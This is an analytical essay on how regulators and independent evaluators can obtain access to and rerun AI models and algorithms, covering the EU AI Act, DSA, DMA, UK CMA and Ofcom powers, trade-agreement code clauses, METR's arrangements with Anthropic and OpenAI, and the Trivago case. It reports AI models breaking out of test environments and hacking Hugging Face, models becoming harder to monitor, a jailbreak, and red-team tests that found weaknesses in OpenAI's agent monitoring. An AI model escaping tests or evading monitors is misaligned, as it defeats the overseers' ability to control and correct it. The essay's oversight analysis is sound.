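The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies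 had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered access to a model under Article 92 yet. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission moves from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as those about evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves.

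The Commission has threatened to go further. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

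It is also disputed whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted the questions. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even a model that a company never releases may fall under the Act. If a court disagreed, the Commission could lose access in the cases where a rerun would be most useful. A model already on sale when it misbehaves in a test should be an easier case, because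 the provider already has obligations for it.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues instead that access is necessary, but that providers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants them to disclose those choices under a public classification. This would also help an investigator running the model, who otherwise has to decide what counts as a failure without knowing what the company decided.

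### High-risk systems and the last-resort rule on source code

Article 92 applies to general-purpose models. A bank's credit-scoring system or an employer's recruitment software is more likely to be a "high-risk" AI system. These systems have their own rules, enforced mostly by national market surveillance authorities. The amending law, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. No authority can therefore have used these powers to check a system against the high-risk rules yet, and many existing systems may remain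 exempt for years.

Once the rules apply, an authority can demand the provider's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system, if necessary through remote access. Source code is harder to obtain. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority must give reasons and satisfy two conditions:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
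2. It has exhausted testing, auditing and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The final text makes access to source code a last resort, which is consistent with part of Google's 2021 argument against such access. It also makes sense for an investigator to try other methods first.

Two other provisions cover running the system more directly than Article 74, which does not expressly provide for it. The EU's general product-safety rules, which also apply to AI systems, let an authority acquire a sample of a product under a cover identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it. Article 74 allows authorities to do this remotely, so an inspector could open an account as an ordinary customer and test the system without warning the company. The inspector would normally have only black-box access.

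The other provision, *Article 77* of the AI Act, lets a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. The body can do this if documents are not enough to establish whether the system has infringed those rights. The market surveillance authority must organise the testing within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. An equality authority without engineers could use this provision to have someone change the sex or ethnic origin in a set of job applications and compare the system's scores.

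The Act also gives some protection to evidence. Under a rule reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This stops a company from quietly repairing a system before an investigator can rerun it, but the company does not need the authorities' permission to make the change.

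### Article 75a: access to the deployed system

Article 92 is written for the model, whereas customers of ChatGPT or Claude use a deployed system. The Digital Omnibus filled much of this gap by making the AI Office the only enforcer for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some systems of banks and police forces.

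Under the new Article 75a, the Office can order a company to provide access to these systems and explain them. It can also require the company to keep all data and documents needed to check compliance. An investigator could use this power to secure prompts, settings and tool responses before the company deletes them, although it is uncertain whether an old set of weights counts as "data". A company that refuses risks a fine and daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

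The Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy data and question staff. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not challenge the need for the inspection. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision was lawful.

These powers were only a few months old in December 2026, and the Office has announced no order for access under them. The Office can use them only to enforce the AI Act, which barely covers companies favouring their own products. The Commission would therefore turn to the DMA in the earlier marketplace example, even if the marketplace is a very large platform and its ranking model is an AI system.

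### Algorithms under the DSA and the DMA

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids gatekeepers from favouring their own products and services in rankings. To enforce it, the European Commission can require access to data, algorithms and information about testing under Article 21. When it inspects a company's premises under Article 23, it can demand access to IT systems and algorithms and require staff to explain them, with outside experts present. It can also appoint experts to monitor compliance and order gatekeepers to retain documents. It issued retention orders to five gatekeepers in March 2024.

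Article 69 of the DSA grants similar inspection powers. Under Article 72, the Commission can also order a very large platform or search engine to provide access to its databases and algorithms, even outside an inspection. Article 40 also requires the company to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, including those that recommend content.

Neither law makes clear whether "access" to an algorithm includes running it on inputs the Commission chooses. The broader reading seems more plausible, because a ranking model's weights mean little to someone who cannot run it. A company could still argue that handing over code and explanations is enough. The 2026 Regulation on general-purpose models avoids this dispute by listing the kinds of access in detail.

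The Commission has used some of these powers against X, the social network. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system, ordered X to retain documents about future changes to it, and asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs. These APIs let officials directly examine content and how posts spread, but they don't let officials rerun the recommender with one setting changed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened another investigation into X under the DSA in January 2026, over sexually explicit images connected with its AI tool Grok. The Commission has not announced a rerun of a platform's algorithm under either law.

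### Section 69(5): the CMA orders a test

The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* instead leaves the company to run its own system. Under section 69, the CMA can require a person to give it information relevant to its digital markets functions, including information that the person has to obtain or generate. To get this information, the CMA can require a company under section 69(5) to vary its usual conduct towards some or all of its users, or to perform a specified demonstration or test.

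In the marketplace example, the CMA could use the second kind to have the company rerun the 1,000 stored searches with the ownership flag flipped, and then again with the delivery scores recalculated. It could use the first kind to order a live experiment in which 5% of shoppers see rankings produced without the flag. The live experiment would show how real shoppers respond, which rerunning stored searches cannot. It would also affect shoppers who had not agreed to take part, and might reduce the marketplace's sales.

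The power also covers information stored abroad, and the CMA can use it before deciding whether to designate a company as having "strategic market status", the UK counterpart of a gatekeeper. The CMA does not need to suspect the company of wrongdoing.

The CMA's powers are weakest when it comes to supervising tests. Section 71 lets it attend and observe a test only if a company that it has designated, or is investigating for a breach, has already failed to comply with an information notice or to help an appointed expert. A company that returns plausible but misleading results may never trigger that right. The CMA can address this in advance by appointing a "skilled person" under section 79 to report on the matter. The company must give that person all reasonable assistance, including access to equipment and services, and the CMA can make the company pay for the report.

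In a breach investigation, CMA officers with a warrant from a court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal can also enter premises in the UK and operate any equipment they find there to produce information. They can require staff to supply passwords and encryption keys. To get the warrant, the CMA must have reasonable grounds to suspect that relevant information is accessible from the premises, and it must show that its other powers have failed or would probably fail. This would be a clumsy way to run thousands of tests, but it could work against a company that will not cooperate. It is much less useful if all the relevant equipment and staff are abroad, where the CMA cannot enter premises.

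Under section 80, anyone who knows or suspects that a breach investigation is under way or likely must not destroy, falsify or conceal relevant information without a reasonable excuse. Similar duties apply in some other cases, such as when a company knows that the CMA is investigating whether to designate it. The duty therefore begins before the CMA asks for anything, whereas the AI Office has to order a company to keep information. The duty does not cover records that the company never made, but the CMA can use section 69 to require a company to start collecting them.

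The CMA designated Google's general search service in October 2025, and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms later that month. It does not appear to have announced a test under section 69(5). This is fairly weak evidence that it has never ordered one, because the CMA usually sends information notices privately.

### Ofcom watches the company's test

Ofcom regulates search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can, like the CMA, require a company to generate information and perform a test. It can also require the company to let it watch remotely, in real time, as a system or algorithm operates or undergoes a test. Unlike the CMA, it can do this even if the company has not broken an earlier order. For example, Ofcom could specify a set of newly created accounts registered to 13-year-olds and watch what a recommender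 system shows them over the next hour.

Watching the system run makes it harder for a company to select favourable results, but it does not prove that the system shown is the one the company uses. To examine the system more closely, Ofcom can appoint a skilled person or carry out an audit, which may include a visit to the company's premises.

Failing to comply with an information notice can lead to a fine and can also be a crime. Ofcom has often used its ordinary information powers, and in October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests. It has not publicly reported a case that depended on a test it watched remotely.

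### Cost and proportionality

Companies may reasonably object to the cost. A large set of agent runs uses expensive computing power, and engineers have to prepare the environment and reconstruct old versions of the system. The Regulation on Article 92 does not settle who pays for the computing. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical resources, in cases of non-compliance. This seems fair, but a company that passes may still have spent a good deal on helping with the test. Regulators can reduce the burden by starting with a small sample and ordering more runs only if the result is unclear.

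The proportionality objection is that these powers are too broad for the problems they address. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024), a response to the CMA's draft guidance, argued that enforcers should intervene only when necessary and as narrowly as possible. It said platforms should still mainly design their own services, because a platform that makes its service worse loses customers, while a regulator that does so is unlikely to suffer much.

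This argument is strongest against an order to vary conduct towards real users, because the CMA would be changing the service before it had established any breach. It is much weaker against a test on stored data, which does not change the service. A rerun may prevent an unnecessary intervention by showing that a ranking model's flag makes no difference. A regulator that cannot test a system may have to impose broader rules because it lacks evidence about which part causes the harm.

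EU procedures include some proportionality safeguards, such as the preference for documents, the duty to give reasons and the last-resort rule on source code. Each step takes time, so a regulator investigating an AI agent may do better to order the company to preserve the evidence first, where the law allows it, and argue about access afterwards.

### Can a test be self-incriminating?

A company might also object that a compulsory test forces it to produce evidence against itself. EU law gives companies limited protection against this. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to supply facts and documents, but not answers that would amount to admitting an infringement. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right not to incriminate oneself does not cover material that exists independently of the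 suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant or breath and blood samples.

Existing weights, code and logs fit this second description well, so the objection is fairly weak when a regulator runs the system itself. An order under section 69(5) is less straightforward, because the results do not exist until the company generates them. A test on specified inputs is still closer to a breath sample than to a confession, because the company has to produce the measurement but does not choose the result. The objection is stronger when the regulator asks why an engineer added a bonus to the marketplace's delivery scores, since a truthful answer might admit the infringement.

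In the UK, if the CMA compels someone to answer questions in an interview, prosecutors can use the answers against that person only in limited circumstances, such as a prosecution for giving false information. The CMA also cannot demand communications covered by legal professional privilege. A company might try to keep its internal tests privileged by having its lawyers commission them, but privilege would not stop the CMA from ordering a new test.

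### Source code in trade agreements

Many recent trade agreements restrict governments' ability to demand the source code of foreign software. These clauses are meant to stop countries from making companies hand over valuable code, which might end up with local competitors, as a condition of entering the market. The clauses differ in ways that matter to an investigator.

Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has among the broadest protections, covering both source code and any "algorithm expressed in that source code". It bars governments from demanding either as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. It expressly lets regulators require code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A regulator could therefore obtain a system's code after an accident,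 but a law requiring every developer to deposit its code before launch might breach the agreement.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement the UK joined in December 2024, contains a similar ban. The ban covers only mass-market software and has no comparable exception for investigations. The UK could argue that a demand to one company in one case is not a condition of selling the software.

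The ban in Article 207 of the EU-UK trade agreement is wider because it is not limited to conditions of sale. The article exempts demands by courts, by competition authorities acting under competition law, and by regulators protecting the public's safety online. The CMA and Ofcom can probably rely on these exemptions. It is less certain that the AI Office could demand a UK developer's code, because the article does not mention AI regulators. The Office would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for public safety.

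These clauses should rarely prevent a rerun. An investigator can run and perturb a system through an API without seeing its code, and a company ordered to perform a test itself does not have to hand over its code. White-box access is a harder case, because negotiators wrote most of the clauses with ordinary programs in mind. Weights are not instructions written by a programmer, so they do not fit the usual meaning of source code. A company could argue that weights express an algorithm, but the American clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code.

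A company usually cannot enforce such a clause itself and has to persuade its government to bring a dispute. When the EU and the UK adopted their laws in 2024, neither had a trade agreement with the United States that included such a clause, so the American developers of most leading models could not rely on one.

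## What happens when access rests on consent, or a company refuses?

These legal powers remain largely untried, and outsiders have run the leading companies' models mainly because the companies agreed. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had put several such agreements in writing, with different rules on what outsiders may see and publish. X refused a French request for its recommendation algorithm, and the dispute became a criminal case.

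### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

In 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with the nonprofit METR to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models during the company's own tests. Anthropic gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary, but METR could not enforce this.

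When Anthropic introduced the agreement, it did not mention a right for METR to rerun the models or say who may redact METR's findings. The omission of rerun rights matters because reruns helped correct Anthropic's first account of the incidents.

According to The Decoder, METR had already asked that investigators be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. It wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

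Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of what happened. But to rerun the incident, an outsider would need the same version of Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off.

METR also has to rely on Anthropic's search for other incidents, which Anthropic widened to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no new case of similar severity. Six people couldn't read that many transcripts, but they could test the search by planting altered copies of the known incidents and checking whether Claude flags them.

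### METR's staff inside Anthropic

A broader arrangement began in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its own risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic has given them equipment and workspace.

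The publication terms are fairly generous. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the missing information. If METR could not do this, readers could not tell a harmless redaction from one that hides a serious problem.

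METR's team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's researchers rerun models and edit their transcripts, so METR can probably do the same, although an explicit right would be safer. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's visiting and embedded assessors

OpenAI's first arrangement of this kind was much shorter. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events between 26 June and 13 July. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. Those 18 days may be enough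 to establish what the agents did, but they probably do not include the training that would explain why.

A second visit went beyond records: one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in October that they found several new weaknesses. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. METR had done a similar three-week test of part of Anthropic's monitoring in March.

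In November OpenAI announced longer-term agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor's ability to run or alter a system depends on the scope it has agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. "Confidential information" could cover far more than Anthropic's preset categories, and a delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI releases the model before the findings come out.

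Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release, and it lets the testers use their own methods. Embedded assessors can also examine how the company uses and supervises its models internally, which nobody can learn from testing them through an API.

### The United States asks, and sometimes insists

American officials also rely on consent, at least formally. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

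The same month, the Commerce Department used a much blunter power, placing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic shut off access to both models until 1 July. Masnick writes on Techdirt that a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) triggered the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

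Export controls govern who may receive a technology but don't entitle officials to run it. They can still make testing easier to obtain, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its two best products overnight is likely to agree to a nominally voluntary test. But the government doesn't have to publish a test result before it acts. In the Anthropic case, rerunning the jailbreak on the deployed system with its filters on would have been a quick way to find out how serious the problem was. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what officials test and how.

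The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, made a separate pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, so the accord does not in itself give officials access.

Three proposals in Congress would replace some of this with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them, and none had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would be likely to run the tests:

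- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it offers the clearest route to officials running a model themselves. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator could refuse approval until it had seen satisfactory tests, but this is not the same as a right to run them.
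- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards. An evaluator would therefore have no federal threshold against which to pass or fail a model.

A law can require a model to be evaluated but leave the developer or a contractor in control of the tests, as the British powers do. In the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, the wording on access to the model itself will therefore matter more than the word "evaluation".

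### X refuses a French request

According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), the French case began with two complaints on 12 January 2025. Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, alleged that changes to X's algorithm had reduced the diversity of views on the platform and that Elon Musk had personally intervened in running it. A cybersecurity director in the French public administration complained of a major change to the algorithm and a surge of hateful content.

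The Paris prosecutor's office opened a criminal investigation in July 2025. According to X, French authorities asked for access to its recommendation algorithm and for real-time data about all users' posts, which outside experts would analyse. X said it had not complied.

X objected in particular to the experts, naming David Chavalarias, who had led a campaign encouraging people to leave X, and Maziyar Panahi, who had worked with him on research that X considered hostile. Panahi told Reuters that his name had come up by mistake and that the research had no hostile intent. X also called the investigation politically motivated, accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech, and said it was defending its users' data and its own right to due process. Bothorel asked in response whether the company believed itself above French, European and even American law.

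A company has good reason to object to an expert who has campaigned against it. That objection is a reason to choose another expert, or to let experts from both sides run the same test, but it does not justify refusing every test.

X's objection about data is also partly justified. To test whether a change favoured certain accounts, investigators could run the old and new versions of the recommender on a sample of stored posts and user histories, and compare which posts each version ranked highest. They would not need a live feed of every post, and a feed that began in July 2025 could not show the effect of an earlier change. The sample would still contain private information about what people had read and followed, so X could reasonably insist on safeguards.

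The political objection is harder to resolve. Whoever chooses the accounts and decides what counts as a "diverse" set of posts can influence the result, and prosecutors could use that discretion against a platform whose owner they dislike. But X's refusal leaves the public with only the competing claims of the company and its critics. X published part of its recommendation code in 2023, but without the training data or model weights, so outsiders could not use it to rerun the system.

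France also ordinarily imposes only a small fine for refusing a prosecutor's request for data. The fine is €3,750, or up to €18,750 for a company, far below the turnover-based fines X could face under the DSA.

The investigation then grew to cover X's chatbot, Grok, which had made sexualised images of women and children and written posts that questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. On 3 February 2026 the authorities searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and the former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The prosecutor's office described its approach as constructive and said it wanted X to comply with French law. X denied any wrongdoing and called the search "staged", and Musk called it a "political attack".

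A search can secure emails, documents and perhaps copies of code, but it is a poor way to obtain a working recommender. That depends on trained weights and huge amounts of user data, most of it probably stored outside France. More than a year had passed since the first complaints, so X may also have replaced the version they concerned.

On 6 May 2026 the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, to be led by investigating judges. It asked the judges to place X Corp, X AI, X.AI Holdings, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation, by warrant if necessary. Those under formal investigation are suspects and have not been found guilty. Hendrix's timeline, last updated on 8 May, ends with that request and records no test of the algorithm by French investigators.

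One of the suspected offences is falsifying the operation of a data processing system as part of an organised group. It comes from a chapter of the French criminal code aimed mainly at hacking, so X could argue that a company does not falsify its own system by changing it. A rerun could measure what the change did to users' feeds, but the judges would still have to decide whether the change was a crime.

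### Consent is faster and deeper, while it lasts

Wijk and colleagues published their findings 44 days after the last events they covered, whereas in France almost 13 months passed between the first complaints and the search. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the French prosecutors were building a criminal case on several subjects against a company that resisted. Compulsion can also work quickly when officials only want to stop something, as it did with the export controls. But getting a complicated system to run properly takes help from the people who built it, and a hostile company has little reason to give it.

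Cooperation has also produced deeper access than legal compulsion so far. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The European Commission now has the legal power to demand similar access but has not yet used it.

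Private evaluators can also be a security risk. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, and in one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Independence is the weakest part of the consent model. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. The ban on vetoes in those terms addresses part of the criticism, but METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill to return. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its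 examiners.

Payment raises a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially, but it is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better. METR is in a stronger position because it accepts no payment for its assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies give it free access and tokens.

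METR has nevertheless published unwelcome conclusions. In October it called Anthropic's August risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also compared the report's public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Readers learned that the public wording was too confident, but they could not check most of the evidence.

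A regulator with legal powers does not need a company's permission to return, which should make it easier to publish such criticism. Those powers do not guarantee its independence from the government of the day, and companies will repeat X's complaint about French prosecutors wherever officials test political content.

Consent can also end without warning. METR's pilot let companies withdraw silently and required their approval to publish non-public facts. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. The institute had no power to insist, so the decision was Anthropic's. The institute still worked with Anthropic on the July incident.

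## What have competition and consumer authorities learned from testing algorithms?

Competition and consumer authorities have investigated ranking and pricing algorithms for years, usually by using legal powers rather than relying on a company's consent. They have seldom had to run an algorithm, because emails and business records often proved the case. A useful exception is an Australian lawsuit against Trivago, a hotel price comparison website, in which two experts analysed the ranking algorithm and disagreed about what mattered most in it. Economists have developed laboratory tests for collusion between pricing algorithms, and authorities could adapt these tests.

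### Four ways to examine an algorithm

The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt's *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), a joint study by the French and German competition authorities, describes four methods:

1. Read the source code. This suits an algorithm that follows rules a programmer wrote better than one that learns from data.
2. Compare past inputs with the outputs they produced. Authorities already do similar statistical work. In its Google Shopping case, the European Commission reportedly analysed about 1.7 billion search queries.
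3. Run the algorithm on inputs that the authority chooses, including pairs that differ in only one small respect.
4. Build a simpler model that imitates the algorithm, and study the imitation. The authority then has to show that the imitation is close enough to the original to count as evidence.

Only the third method lets an authority perturb the algorithm itself. The authority can send its own inputs to the system that customers use, through the website, an API or a formal request for results. If the algorithm learns from queries, repeated searches for a product may look like rising demand and push up its price. Alternatively, the authority can run a copy in a sandbox and, if the algorithm learns, freeze its parameters during the test. A frozen copy is easier to analyse, but it may behave unrealistically because it can no longer adapt.

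If an authority suspects that several companies' algorithms influence one another, it may have to run them together in one sandbox and control them all at once. One company's own computers would probably be unsuitable. A joint sandbox would reproduce some of the feedback between rivals that an isolated test misses, but the authority would hold several competitors' secrets and would still have to simulate their customers.

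The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt also warn that algorithms are "moving targets". An investigation of a long-running cartel may need every version of the code, so they suggest asking for the company's whole repository, including old versions and programmers' comments. A precise request is hard to write before the authority knows how the algorithm works, so it may do better to send several, each based on the previous answers.

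### Most cases have not needed a test

The study called its advice mostly anticipatory, because few competition cases had examined the inner workings of an algorithm. In a French case about rigged bids for public works, software generated the price lists for fake competing bids. Investigators seized documents that were enough to prove the scheme, so nobody had to analyse the software in detail.

Four years later, Germany's contribution to the OECD's *Algorithmic competition* (2023) still reported only a few such analyses. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had dealt with algorithms in several cases, including one about Lufthansa's fares after the insolvency of its rival Air Berlin. Lufthansa had a monopoly on some routes for a few months, and its tickets cost 25–30% more on average than before. Preliminary investigations found that airlines set the algorithm's parameters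 separately for each flight and manually entered events that the system had not predicted. The Bundeskartellamt did not open formal proceedings because the market had changed, but it said that a company would still be responsible for its prices if it used an algorithm.

The office had also studied rankings on comparison websites and hotel platforms, and was examining how Amazon's price controls affected independent sellers. It was using its own software to screen for rigged bids. Germany said that these cases had improved the office's understanding of algorithms, but that its main tools were still information requests, inspections and interviews.

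### A proposal for routine tests in Australia

Documents are less useful when an authority wants to know whether an algorithm is causing harm before anyone has complained. In 2019 Rod Sims, then chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), said a new branch would test Facebook's and Google's algorithms by "throwing a lot of things" at them. In *Algorithmic Collusion and Scrutiny*, Feiglin (2020) argued that the ACCC would need a new power to do this properly.

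Section 155 of Australia's competition law lets the ACCC demand information and documents, generally when it suspects a breach but also for some other listed purposes. Feiglin pointed out that the section does not expressly allow the ACCC to run experiments on a company's system. Another power, section 95ZK, covers official inquiries where there is no suspected breach, but it does not directly authorise experiments either.

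Feiglin's "algorithm scrutiny power" would give the ACCC a standard API for sending chosen inputs to a company's algorithm and receiving the outputs in a common format. The company might connect the API to a sandboxed copy instead of the live system. The ACCC could use it to look for self-preferencing in rankings, or for pricing algorithms that punish rivals for cutting prices. A standard interface would make repeated tests cheaper and might reduce the burden on companies that operate in several countries.

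Feiglin acknowledged that the power might seem too interventionist when nobody had proved a case of colluding algorithms, and that it raised concerns about privacy, data security and regulatory creep. The API would also have to accept inputs that customers never see. The ACCC's case against Trivago depended on one such input, the payment a supplier offers for a better position. The UK's CMA has since gained the power to order tests, but the company runs them.

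### What the experts received in the Trivago case

Trivago showed several offers for each hotel and displayed one prominently in green. Booking sites paid Trivago whenever a user clicked on their offer, whether or not the user booked a room. They chose how much to bid per click, and Trivago did not show an offer if the bid was too low. The ACCC alleged that Trivago misled consumers by presenting the green offer as the cheapest, or as better in some other way, when these payments heavily influenced which offer it displayed in green.

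The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes the technical evidence in detail. The ACCC called Victor Bajanov of the data firm Quantium, and Trivago called David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist. Their material included source code, pseudocode (a plain description of the program's steps), written explanations, and data on offers in four capital cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. Parkes had some of the algorithm's weights that Trivago did not initially give Bajanov, who estimated them by reverse engineering.

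The algorithm scored every offer and put the one with the highest score in the green position. Its inputs included the room price, the payment per click and a "priority modifier" that adjusted the payment. It did not use other features of an offer, such as free breakfast or free cancellation.

The data included offers that Trivago had filtered out because of low bids. Some of these were the cheapest, and an investigator looking only at the website would never have seen them. However, the records did not show which offers users had seen, and they covered only three days of a case that spanned almost three years.

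### How much did the payments matter?

Bajanov first measured how each input affected the score and found that room price had the greatest influence. He then asked what determined which offer won. Many offers had no realistic chance of winning, so the factors that separated them from one another did little to explain which offer won. He compared this to a sprint, in which age may explain much of the difference between slow runners without explaining who comes first. To answer this second question, he trained a statistical model called a gradient boosting model to predict the winners from the recorded data.

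Parkes used the algorithm itself. He changed the inputs and calculated how often the changes would produce a different winner, which is a perturbation of recorded cases. The two methods gave very different results:

| Input | Importance in predicting the actual winners (Bajanov) | Importance when the inputs change (Parkes) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
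| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Parkes explained the gap with an example about apartment rents. If landlords know that nobody will visit an overpriced apartment, they all charge about the same rent. Because rent then hardly varies, a statistical model may find that natural light explains tenants' choices much better than rent does, but it would be wrong to conclude that tenants don't care about rent. In Parkes's view, booking sites likewise competed until their prices were close together, and the payment then worked as a tiebreaker.

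The tiebreaker argument is persuasive when offers cost almost the same, but many did not. The experts agreed that the green offer was more expensive than another available offer in 66.8% of listings. It was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, but more than 10% above it in 11.3%.
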